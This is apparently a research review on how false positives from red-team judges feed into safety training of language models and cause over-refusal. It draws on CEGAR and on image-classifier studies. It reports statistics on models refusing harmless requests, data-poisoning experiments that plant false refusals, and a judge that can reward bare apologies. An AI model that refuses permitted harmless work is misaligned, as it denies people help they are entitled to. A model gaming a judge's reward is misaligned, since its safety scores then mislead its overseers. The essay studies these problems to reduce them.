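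This would do little harm if such problems were equally common in all attempts. But a response that triggers a provider's filter is more likely than average to be harmful. Suppose that 40% of the 50 real failures and 5% of the 950 other attempts cannot be scored. The unscored group then contains 20 real failures and about 48 other attempts, so about 30% of it is real failures. Only 14% of the first judge's reports were real, so the tool would discard a group with about twice that share.

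Counting these attempts as unsuccessful also makes the model look safer than it is. Even a perfect judge would find only 30 real failures among the attempts it could score and report a rate of 3%. If the team records the other 68 separately, it can report that the true rate is between 3% and 9.8%, depending on how many of them were real. The actual rate of 5% is within that range.

The record should also give the reason. If a filter in the product blocked the response, users would never have received it, and the attack failed. If the judge refused to read the response, users could have received all of it.

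### How much checking a finding deserves

Whether a person should check a finding depends on how likely it is to be real and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the finding is real, which is the judge's precision if the team knows nothing else about it. M is the cost of leaving a real failure in place, F the cost of correcting the model for a false one, and C the cost of a check. Without a check, the team has two options:

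- dismiss the finding, at an expected cost of pM
- correct the model, at an expected cost of (1 − p)F

A check that always gives the right answer costs only C, so it is worthwhile when C is lower than both of these.

A finding from the first judge has p = 0.14. Suppose that a check takes one hour of work, a false correction does damage equivalent to 20 hours, and a missed failure does damage equivalent to 100. Dismissing the finding would then lose about 14 hours on average and correcting the model would lose about 17, so the one-hour check is clearly better. Under these assumptions, a check is worthwhile for any finding whose probability of being real is between 1% and 95%. If a missed failure did only 5 hours of damage, dismissing the finding would lose 0.7 hours on average, so a one-hour check would not be worthwhile.

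If reviewers mistakenly dismiss a fraction a of real failures and accept a fraction b of false ones, the expected time for a check, including time lost to these mistakes, is C + paM + (1 − p)bF. With both fractions at 10%, the expected time in the example rises from 1 hour to about 4, still far less than either option without a check.

The result changes for very serious harms. If a missed failure counts as a loss of 10,000 hours, the average loss with the same check is about 139 hours, nearly all from real failures that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. The loss from correcting the model without a check is still 17 hours. Checking is better only if reviewers wrongly dismiss at most about 1 in 100 real failures. A team should therefore not let a single reviewer dismiss a finding about a mass-casualty weapon, even if most such findings are false.

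F is usually the hardest loss to estimate because it depends on how many harmless requests the corrected model would refuse. A team that omits F effectively sets it to zero and, under the rule, would correct the model after every report.

In CEGAR, an exact check makes both a and b zero, provided the tool reaches an answer and the specification and system description are correct. Unlike a second judge, it never discards a real counterexample, and every report that passes is real, however rare real failures are. The check needs only computing time, so verifiers can run it on every counterexample without estimating p, M or F.

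## What to change after a false alarm: the checker or the system

Once a team knows that a report is false, it has to decide what to change, if anything. CEGAR changes only the checker, by refining its abstraction, while safety training changes the system by teaching a language model to refuse harmful requests.

### Four possible responses

| | Change the checker | Change the system |
|---|---|---|
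| Real failure | The failure remains, but the checker stops reporting it | The failure disappears |
| False alarm | The alarm disappears and the system keeps all its behaviour | The system can lose acceptable behaviour |

Removing a real error code from Static Driver Verifier's model of Windows belongs in the top left cell. CEGAR's refinement step belongs in the bottom left, and training a model on a false positive belongs in the bottom right.

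Vechev, Yahav and Yorsh (2010), in *Abstraction-Guided Synthesis of Synchronization*, describe a tool that can respond to the same alarm in either way. Their example is a program with three threads that run in parallel:

```
Thread 1:  x = x + z;  x = x + z
Thread 2:  z = z + 1;  z = z + 1
Thread 3:  y1 = f(x);  y2 = x;  assert y1 != y2
```

All variables start at 0, and f gives 3 if x is 1, 6 if x is 2 and 5 otherwise. In one order of steps, Thread 3 computes y1 when x is 1, which gives 3, and x has risen to 3 by the time the thread reads it into y2. Both values are 3, so the assertion fails, and the failure is real. The tool can remove it by making Thread 2's two steps atomic, so that no other thread can run between them. Then z jumps from 0 to 2, and x can only be 0, 2 or 4. Since y1 is then either 5 or 6, it can never equal y2.

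But the tool's first abstraction records only whether y1 and y2 are odd or even. Since y1 can be either and y2 is always even, the abstraction still allows both to be 6, and the tool reports a false alarm. It now has two options:

- It can make Thread 1 atomic as well. Then x can only be 0 or 4, y1 is always 5, and the abstraction is precise enough to prove the assertion.
- It can switch to an abstraction that records the lowest and highest value of each variable. With y1 between 5 and 6 and y2 between 0 and 4, the proof succeeds without another change to the program.

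Both options produce a correct program and a proof. But the program from the first option can no longer reach x = 2, even though the runs that reached it were acceptable. Vechev and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a finer abstraction typically takes more computation and a restricted program with a proof may be worth more than a less restricted one without. They also suggest choosing between fixes by how much they restrict the program, for example by the number or length of the atomic sections. A developer who trains a model on an unchecked false positive also gives up acceptable behaviour, but doesn't know it and gets no proof.

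### Repairing the system

Counterexample-guided repair is a loop much like CEGAR that changes the system on purpose. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, describe a version for reinforcement learning agents, which learn a task by trial and reward:

1. Search for counterexamples, which here are starting situations from which the agent ends up in an unsafe state.
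2. Change the agent so that it earns as much reward as possible while staying safe from every starting situation on the list.
3. Search again, add any new counterexamples to the list, and repeat until the agent is safe from all of them.

If the search is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists, an agent that comes out of this loop is safe, but the loop may never end. Because this repair loop acts on every result, it also needs the search to be sound, a term Boetius and Leue use for a search that produces only genuine counterexamples. CEGAR can start from a search that is often wrong because it tests each result before acting on it.

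Simulating every possible change to the agent would take too long, so Boetius and Leue propose a safety critic, a learned model that scores how safe a situation is, with negative scores meaning unsafe. The critic makes mistakes too, so the loop corrects it along with the agent. This extra correction forces the critic to give a negative score to every real counterexample on the list, but doesn't force it to score known safe situations as safe. Only its ordinary training limits its false alarms. If it scores safe behaviour as unsafe, the agent has to avoid that behaviour and may earn less reward. Boetius and Leue had not yet tested the method in experiments.

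*Abstract Model Repair* (2015) uses a checker that can answer "true", "false" or "undefined" when it checks a property on the abstraction. An undefined property may be either true or false of the real system. Refinement should then come before repair, because a repair could damage a system that was already correct. A red-team judge could likewise answer "undefined" in cases such as the chemistry requests that experts disagreed on, and developers could leave those findings out of training until someone had settled them.

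### Refining a judge

A judge resembles an abstraction because it treats many different responses alike. A judge that flags a refusal for mentioning a bomb treats the refusal like instructions for building one. To refine the judge, a developer would add a distinction that separates the two, such as whether the response contains any steps toward building a bomb.

The judge needs enough information to tell safe responses from dangerous ones. "Yes, you can safely mix those two" is correct if the request was about vinegar and olive oil, but dangerous if it was about bleach and ammonia. If the judge reads only the response, no rule about its wording can separate the two cases, so the developer has to give the judge the request as well.

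Refining a judge is riskier than refining an abstraction. Splitting a group of states in an abstraction never hides a real failure, but a new rule that exempts some responses from being flagged may exempt harmful ones. For example, a rule that exempts every response that opens with a refusal would also exempt one that refuses and then gives harmful instructions. The developer therefore has to test each refinement on known harmful responses.

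*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop to revise guardrails, written rules that flag harmful conversations with a chatbot. The loop narrows a rule that caused a false positive, and it broadens a rule or writes a new one after a missed failure. It keeps a change only if the F1 score on labelled harmful and benign conversations does not fall. F1 is an average of precision and recall, where recall is the share of harmful conversations that the rules flag.

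Starting from 100 labelled conversations, the loop raised precision from 73% to 91% and recall from 94% to 96%, while reducing the number of rules from 23 to 6. On 652 new conversations, half of them harmful, precision was 90% and recall was 93%. At least on this dataset, refinement removed many false positives without missing more harmful conversations.

F1 alone is a weak safeguard, though. If a change raised precision from 73% to 90% but lowered recall from 94% to 80%, F1 would rise from 82% to 85% and the loop would keep the change, even though the rules would miss 20% of harmful conversations instead of 6%. A stricter loop could reject any change that lowers recall.

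A refinement can also fit the flagged case too closely. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) corrects rules that predict whether a simulated car will stay safely in its lane. When a prediction disagrees with the simulation, the method finds the smallest change to the driving conditions that makes the two agree. A language model then edits the rule near the boundary marked by that change, and the method rejects edits that make previously correct predictions wrong.

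Gaaloul and colleagues warn that such edits can overfit to the observed runs. For example, a judge with a new exemption for headlines about pizza-powered cars would still flag the next obvious joke. The driving example is also easier than red-teaming because the simulator independently shows whether the car stayed in its lane, while a person has to judge most chat responses.

### Why a false correction is hard to undo

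Suppose a model receives only three requests: for bomb instructions, for a list of household cleaners that are dangerous to mix, and for a soup recipe. It can answer or refuse each one, so there are 2³ = 8 possible models. Only the model that refuses the first request and answers the other two is fully acceptable.

A red team reports that the current model gives bomb instructions, so the developer requires it to refuse. This rules out the four models that answer the bomb request, all of them unacceptable, and leaves the right model among the other four. Then the judge wrongly flags the answer about cleaners, and the developer requires a refusal there too. This rules out two more models, including the right one. The remaining two both refuse the question about cleaners and differ only on the soup.

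The same reasoning holds for any number of requests. Let A be the set of acceptable models and C the set of models that satisfy every correction so far. Correcting a real failure removes only unacceptable models from C, but correcting a false positive can remove acceptable ones. Later corrections can't restore them, because a correction never adds models to C.

A search for harmful output will not reveal the mistake, because a refusal to list dangerous cleaners is not harmful. Every later attack on that request will fail, and the model will seem to the red team to be resisting it.

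CEGAR's refinements also work in only one direction, but they remove only behaviour that the system does not have.

### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that the developer tests only for harm. If the developer also requires the model to answer the question about cleaners, no model can satisfy both that requirement and the false finding. One of the two must be wrong, so someone has a reason to reread the finding. But this protects only the harmless requests that someone thought to include, and similar ones if the training generalises well.

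Rewarding helpful answers is a weaker protection. Boetius and Leue's repair loop maximises reward among the agents that satisfy its safety constraints. In the example, with a reward for helpful answers, the loop would select the model that answers the soup request over the one that refuses everything. The reward could not restore the answer about cleaners, because the constraints take priority over it. Safety training of language models usually uses weighted examples instead of absolute constraints, so enough good answers to similar questions can outweigh one false correction.

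The argument also depends on corrections lasting. A neural network does not keep a list of them, and later training can undo earlier changes. Boetius and Leue describe how this could make their own method loop forever, because after an update the critic might stop recognising old counterexamples and the agent might return to its original unsafe behaviour. Their remedy is to keep the old failures in the training data, which would also preserve any false ones. Without that remedy, real corrections can be lost along with false ones, so forgetting is not a reliable way to recover acceptable behaviour.

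### Which false positives do damage

Some false positives do little harm even if a developer acts on them. If the judge mistakes a refusal of a harmful request for compliance, the correction trains the model to refuse a request it already refused. In the three-request example, this correction would not rule out any acceptable model.

In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight judges, 32 of OpenAI Moderation's 34 false flags on Llama-3 appeared to be misread refusals. Training Llama-3 to refuse all 34 requests would therefore probably change its behaviour on only the other two. However, the comparison used only harmful requests, and misread refusals could make up a much smaller share of false flags on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests.

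The damage also depends on how the developer corrects the model. Training it toward a standard refusal does little damage, but using the flagged response as an example of what to avoid would penalise a refusal. That could make the model less likely to refuse or less likely to explain why.

A harmless answer to a harmful-sounding request is a more serious case. Training the model to refuse instead of joking about a pizza-powered Tesla could teach it to refuse satire. The damage depends on whether the model should have answered the request at all. When it responded to a bomb request with a recipe for sauce, a refusal would have been just as good, so training it to refuse that request does no harm.

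When the judge flags a proper answer to a benign request, such as the one about cleaners, correcting the model does only harm. It teaches the model to refuse a question it should answer and may lead it to refuse similar questions.

We therefore can't tell from a judge's precision alone how much over-refusal it will cause. Many of OpenAI Moderation's false flags would do little damage, while a judge with far higher precision could do more if all its false flags were on proper answers to benign questions. In the calculation for checking a finding, F, the harm from a false correction, should be close to zero when the judge misread a refusal and much higher when it flagged a proper answer.

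### A workable task that looks impossible

Engineers who design controllers face a similar choice when their tools report that no controller can meet the goal. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) treats controller design as a game between a controller and the system it must control. A counterexample in this game is a strategy for the system that prevents the controller from meeting its goal.

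Their method merges states, as CEGAR does, to keep the game small. Dahrendorf's *Summary* (2008) explains that the controller keeps only the moves available in every state of a merged group, while its opponent gets every move available in any of them. A controller that can win under this rule can also win the real game, so the result is safe to rely on. But the rule can take away moves that the controller needs.

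A robot may start in either of two rooms, one with its only exit on the left and the other with its only exit on the right. If the abstraction merges the rooms, it allows only moves that are available in both, so the robot has none. This counts as a loss, and the tool reports that no controller can succeed, even though a robot that can see which room it is in can always leave.

The method tests such a counterexample by working backwards from the end of the opponent's strategy. At each step, it keeps only the real states from which the opponent can force a loss. If no starting state is left, the counterexample is spurious and the method splits the merged groups. Here it would separate the two rooms, and the robot would regain its moves. A designer who had trusted the first result might have abandoned the task or added an unnecessary door to one of the rooms.

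If the robot cannot tell the rooms apart and gets only one attempt, the failure is real and no finer abstraction will remove it. The designer has to change the system, for example by adding a sensor. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (2014) deals with controllers like this, which cannot observe everything about their surroundings.

### When the label is wrong and the classifier is right

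Research on image classifiers has measured the effects of repeatedly changing a system through training in response to false alarms. In adversarial training, a program slightly alters images to make the classifier change its answer, and the classifier then learns to give the original label anyway. A common rule limits each pixel's change to at most ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The method assumes that changes this small never alter what the picture shows.

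*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the assumption fails for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. A classifier that answers 5 is now correct, but adversarial training counts the answer as a failure and teaches the classifier to answer 3.

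The researchers altered 100 test digits automatically, moving each toward a similar digit of a different class. One researcher also altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. With ε at 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones.

A classifier without special training agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered images that people now read as a different digit. One trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on only 16%. Classifiers trained against larger changes generally did worse than those trained against smaller ones.

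Another classifier came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test images, it would keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, about the same as if it had always given the original label. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the specification was wrong because it required the original label even on images that now showed a different digit.

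A better limit on the changes would help, but a perfect one may not be achievable. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tested the effect of the labels more directly in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They retrained two digit classifiers on 500 images that a program had altered to look like other digits. They did this once with each image's original label and once with the label that a majority of ten people chose for it.

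| Classifier before retraining | Labels used | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy under small attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not retrained | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Original | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary | Human | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Not retrained | 96.2% | 88.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Original | 92.0% | 17.4% |
| Adversarially trained | Human | 99.0% | 52.1% |

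With the original labels, the ordinary classifier became worse than random guessing at recognising ordinary digits. Human labels prevented most of that damage, but the classifier's accuracy on altered digits fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.9%.

The last row shows later training undoing earlier training. Even with human labels, retraining cut the second classifier's resistance to small attacks from 88.9% to 52.1%. When Rauter and colleagues instead trained an ordinary classifier on both types of altered image together, it reached 79% under small attacks and 71% on digits whose meaning had changed. These two measures come from only 100 images each, so the figures are rough.

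Searching for harder variants of a mislabelled example may worsen the effect of the wrong label. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, argues that when a normal scene is mislabelled "anomaly", adversarial training exaggerates its normal features. The detector then has to learn to flag a scene that looks even more normal. A red team that generates variations on a false finding could similarly collect many harmless responses for the model to unlearn.

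The problem also appears in more realistic pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) studies attacks on images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its best classifier gave the original label to 74% of attacked images. The paper estimates from a small study that people would reach only about 90%, because roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels.

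If the classifier got all of those images "wrong", they would account for 10 of its 26 percentage points of reported failures. A classifier that reached 90% by fixing only its real failures would have only false failures left, and to score any higher it would have to learn wrong answers. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that researchers need to change the attack so that it produces only images that still fit their labels.

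## How corrections spread to harmless requests

The three-request example in the last section assumed that a correction changes only one answer. In practice, a language model generalizes from a limited set of training examples to new requests, so a correction also changes its responses to similar requests. Developers rely on this because they can't list every harmful request in advance. But it can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests.

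Over-refusal can therefore start from a false correction, such as training the model to refuse the question about household cleaners, or from a correct one that spreads too far. For example, a developer might train the model only to refuse bomb instructions, and it might then also refuse the question about cleaners. Checking findings before training prevents false corrections but doesn't stop correct ones from spreading.

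### Refusals attach to the harmless parts of a request

Most of the words in a harmful request are usually harmless. If someone asks for help making a fake testimonial video, only the fakery is a problem, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model then learns to refuse in response to the harmless parts too, such as the mention of a video. They call these parts refusal triggers.

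To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests in a training set, removing the harm and keeping everything else. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then produced three further versions, each less like the original, and the last was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

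Xue and colleagues took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which had answered most harmful requests, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples). One run used only harmful requests paired with refusals. Another added ordinary harmless requests paired with helpful answers, each weighted four times as heavily as a refusal. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless rewrites.

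| Version of the request | Before fine-tuning | Refusals only | With ordinary harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Same content in other words | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| One detail dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Several details dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused even the vaguest versions 96% of the time, so it may have been refusing almost everything. In the run with harmless data, refusal fell from 71% to 45% as the requests moved away from the original wording, which fits the idea that refusals spread by similarity. Llama 2 showed the same pattern under a slightly different training method, with refusal falling from 67% to 32%. But Llama 2 already refused the vaguest versions less often before this training (3% against 22%), so the new training may explain only part of that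 fall.

The researchers also compared Llama 2's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a request. Among ordinary requests, the ones it refused had activations closer to those of the refusal triggers than the ones it answered did.

### A few hundred matched examples

Xue and colleagues then used the harmless rewrites as training data. They paired the refusals with 248 harmless examples made from the triggers, replacing about 22,000 ordinary requests. In the next table, the first five rows show how often Llama 3 refused harmless requests, and the last shows how often it answered harmful ones.

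| Test | Before fine-tuning | About 22,000 ordinary examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Grade-school maths | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

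The matched examples reduced over-refusal on every test but did not eliminate it. In the paper's results table, every refusal rate for Llama 3 is higher after training than before, and so is every rate for a second model, Qwen2.5, except on maths, where it stayed at zero. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that refusals fell below their level before training.

The matched examples have to be very close to the harmful requests. When the researchers instead used the versions with one detail dropped, Llama 3 refused 54.6% of everyday requests, almost as many as with ordinary data.

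They also reduced safety, raising the share of harmful requests answered from 1.4% to 8.0%. The size of this increase is uncertain because Xue and colleagues scored responses with a list of refusal phrases, which can misclassify both refusals and answers.

Similarity to harmful requests can't fully explain over-refusal. With ordinary data, the model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. It may have learned to tell the two training sets apart by style, answering requests that looked like the harmless set and refusing everything else. Matched examples would prevent this because they resemble the harmful requests in everything except the harm.

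### Training a model on its own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, came closer to the red-teaming loop by training models on prompts that had drawn harmful responses from them. They collected 64 responses from a model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and three judges voted on whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts that had worked at least once but not every time. They then trained the model on the half that had worked most often, about 1,200 prompts, each paired with a safe response the model had given to it.

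A control model is trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. Another model is trained on the jailbreak prompts mixed one to one with harmless look-alikes, such as long role-play requests with innocent aims.

| Model and training | Successful attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
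| Jailbreak prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Jailbreak prompts and look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

All the jailbreak prompts came from a collection labelled harmful, so these corrections were mostly right. They still raised refusal of plain harmless requests from about 5% to 32% on one model and 55% on the other. The control models refused about as many plain requests as before, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the increase. Adding look-alikes more than halved the corrected models' refusal rates, but both still refused at least three times as many plain requests as before.

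Corrections can also spread from one subject to others. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as targeted propaganda. On three general tests of harmful requests, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although it had trained only on politics. But its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the gain in safety from the general increase in refusals.

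Another comparison tested the effect of adding pairs of political requests to the training data, where each pair shared a topic but differed in intent. On new pairs, refusal of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. The training sets also differed in other ways, so the added pairs may not explain the whole change.

### How the wording of a refusal matters

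Correcting the same failures can cause different amounts of over-refusal, depending on the wording of the refusals used in training. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned several models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They kept the harmful requests the same but varied the responses, some of which gave only reasons for refusing, while others began with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" before the reasons.

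With the stock sentence and the reasons, Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer 61% of the harmless questions in XSTest. With the reasons alone, it failed to answer 29%, and this fell to 20% when the reasons were specific to the request ("counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal"). The model complied with at most 6% of harmful requests in all three cases.

Kim and Kim argue that repeating a stock refusal across many requests encourages the model to refuse based on surface features, such as the words "blow up". In their example, a model trained with the stock refusal would not explain how to blow up a balloon, while a model trained only on reasons did. Moving the refusal sentence from the beginning of the response to the end also reduced unanswered questions from 61% to 40%.

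### How much safety data to use

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this question, added safety examples to the data that teaches models to follow instructions. The models gave fewer harmful responses and their general performance did not suffer, but they also began to refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. The researchers concluded that a small amount of safety data makes a large difference and that the right balance can be hard to find. Later papers, including *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), took from this study a recommended share of 3% safety data, or 300 examples in 10,000.

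A small change in the number of training examples can have a large effect on how often a model refuses. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on 50 randomly chosen jailbreak examples refused 125 of 2,000 jailbreak prompts. With 60 examples, it refused 376, and with 100, it refused 461. The experiment did not test harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether over-refusal jumped at the same point.

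*SafeMol* (2026) trained a chemistry model to refuse dangerous requests about molecules and found that safety gains levelled off at around 2,000 examples. With more data, the model refused fewer harmless questions about hazardous molecules but more requests for safe laboratory procedures. Averaging the refusal rates for both kinds of request could hide these opposite changes.

*DataRx* (2026) mixed different shares of safety data into training on maths problems. Safer models generally refused more of XSTest. When the safety data came from the BeaverTails dataset, a larger share made models less safe, perhaps because many of its examples were noisy.

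The proportion of refusals in the training data may matter more than their number. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased the number of harmful requests behind its refusal examples from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of that kind.

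But when the developers varied only the share of general data across separate training runs, over-refusal moved between 5.4% and 21.2% with no steady trend, so some of the earlier improvement may have been due to chance. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) compared 15 mixtures of safety examples and examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and found that 1,200 of each worked best. That ratio may depend on the model and the examples, since Xue and colleagues got very different results from different kinds of harmless data.

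### Reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a rule or judge rewards the acceptable ones. Xue and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3 with the same harmful requests and the same ordinary harmless data.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
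|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 57.2% | 6.7% |
| Grade-school maths refused | 95.8% | 0% |
| Database tasks refused | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 96% | 67% |
| OR-Bench requests refused | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 1.4% | 8.2% |

Reinforcement learning caused far less over-refusal than supervised fine-tuning on harmless requests that don't resemble the harmful ones, but almost as much on those that sound most harmful. It also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which may be why maths and everyday answers stayed mostly unchanged. With matched examples instead of ordinary data, refusal fell to 57% on OR-Bench and 18% on JailbreakBench, but the model answered 25% of the harmful requests. This is one experiment on one model, so the advantage over supervised fine-tuning may not hold generally.

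Reinforcement learning also makes judge errors harder to catch. A team can review each finding before using it in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the judge scores new responses throughout training. If it flags the proper answer about household cleaners, it can lower the reward each time the model gives that answer.

A judge may also favour refusals regardless of what follows them. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety judges. Its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts include 10,651 refusals, all labelled harmless. A judge trained on these labels can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. If such a judge supplied the reward, a model could score well just by apologising.

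### When the correction was wrong

The closest experiments on false corrections come from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to a model's training data. Al Mamun and colleagues paired harmless requests about chosen groups, such as lawyers or gamers, with refusals. When these pairs made up 2% of the training data, Llama 2 refused 68% of new requests about the chosen groups. For a narrower subject, 0.2% of the data, or 20 false refusals in a training set of 10,000 examples, was enough to produce a refusal rate of 73%.

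A red team could produce that many by accident. If a judge has a precision of 96%, 500 findings will include about 20 false positives. These would do this kind of damage only if they clustered on one subject. In Timm and colleagues' audit, most of the false positives were about chemistry.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary mistakes. Training repeated the data 100 times, which gave the models many chances to learn each false refusal. False positives from a red team would also be less uniform than examples written to produce a particular refusal.

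Even when false refusals made up 12% of the data, the models refused only about 2% of harmless requests on other subjects. The rate stayed this low at least partly because the researchers had added the same requests about other groups, with helpful answers. Like the matched examples of Xue and colleagues, these showed the model exactly what to refuse. Most red-team corrections don't come with such examples, so a false correction could spread further.

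False refusals are hard to find once they are in the training data. Al Mamun and colleagues tried a standard filter, which removes the examples hardest for a model to learn. When it removed half of the training data, it eliminated only 48% of the false refusals, no better than choosing at random. They suggest that a model that can already refuse learns false refusals easily, so these don't stand out. An earlier study, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), found that models trained on false refusals also refused new harmless questions and gave convincing reasons.

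Misread responses to harmful requests may do less damage, for the reasons given in the last section, and the experiment by Gupta and colleagues is a rough check on this. Many of their easier prompts had worked only once in 64 tries. Suppose the three judges together wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses. A prompt that never works would have a 47% chance of being flagged at least once in 64 tries, so some of these prompts were probably false positives. A random half of the prompts includes these false positives, which are absent from the hardest half. Compared with training on the hardest half, training on the random half made the larger model refuse slightly more plain harmless requests (36% against 32%) and the smaller one refuse fewer (44% against 55%). The false positives therefore had no consistent effect, though the two halves also differed in difficulty.

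### What audits of real safety data found

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a widely used Anthropic dataset, part of which came from red-teaming. Paid workers tried to get harmful responses from a model and chose the less harmful of two responses, without being given a definition of harm. Some of their prompts were not attacks, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Of the preferred responses that the auditors labelled, 11.8% refused or explained the harm, 43.7% were still harmful, and 44.5% were harmless only because the model gave no useful answer.

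The auditors trained three small models on the full dataset and on its helpful portion alone. The models refused about 0.1% of XSTest's safe questions when trained on the helpful portion, but between 16% and 34% when trained on the full dataset. Some of these refusals may have reflected confusion rather than caution, because the scoring program counted "I'm sorry" as a refusal even if the model went on to say that it didn't understand.

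When the auditors removed every prompt that mentioned certain identity groups, refusal of safe questions fell from 34% to 23% on one model and from 26% to 21% on another, but rose slightly on the third. This suggests that models had learned to refuse some questions because they named a group. It doesn't show how much of this effect came from false corrections, because the filter removed prompts based on their wording, whether or not their labels were correct.

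*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) later audited the test portion of the same dataset by having a language model review the labels. The model judged the labels wrong for 18.4% of randomly drawn pairs. However, the models in the study differed a lot, and all three agreed on only 38 of the 191 errors that one model confirmed. The audit covered any mistaken preference, so these figures don't measure how often harmless requests were marked as harmful.

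### An experiment that would separate the causes

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of red-team false positives on over-refusal. To do so, researchers could take the findings from a real red-team run, have several people label each one, and train copies of the same model on different selections:

| Copy | Real failures | Proper answers wrongly flagged | How the copy learns to respond to the wrongly flagged requests |
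|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| B | 900 | 100 | Refuse |
| C | 900 | 0 | – |
| D | 900 | 100 | Answer |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of false corrections with the amount of data held constant. Comparing B with C would show what a team gains by discarding false positives, and comparing C with the original model would show how far correct corrections spread on their own. Copy D would test whether false positives are useful as training data. A harmless request that fooled a judge looks harmful but isn't, and the matched examples of Xue and colleagues were effective for the same reason. If D refused fewer harmless requests than C, developers could use false alarms to limit the spread of real corrections, much as CEGAR uses spurious counterexamples to improve its abstraction.

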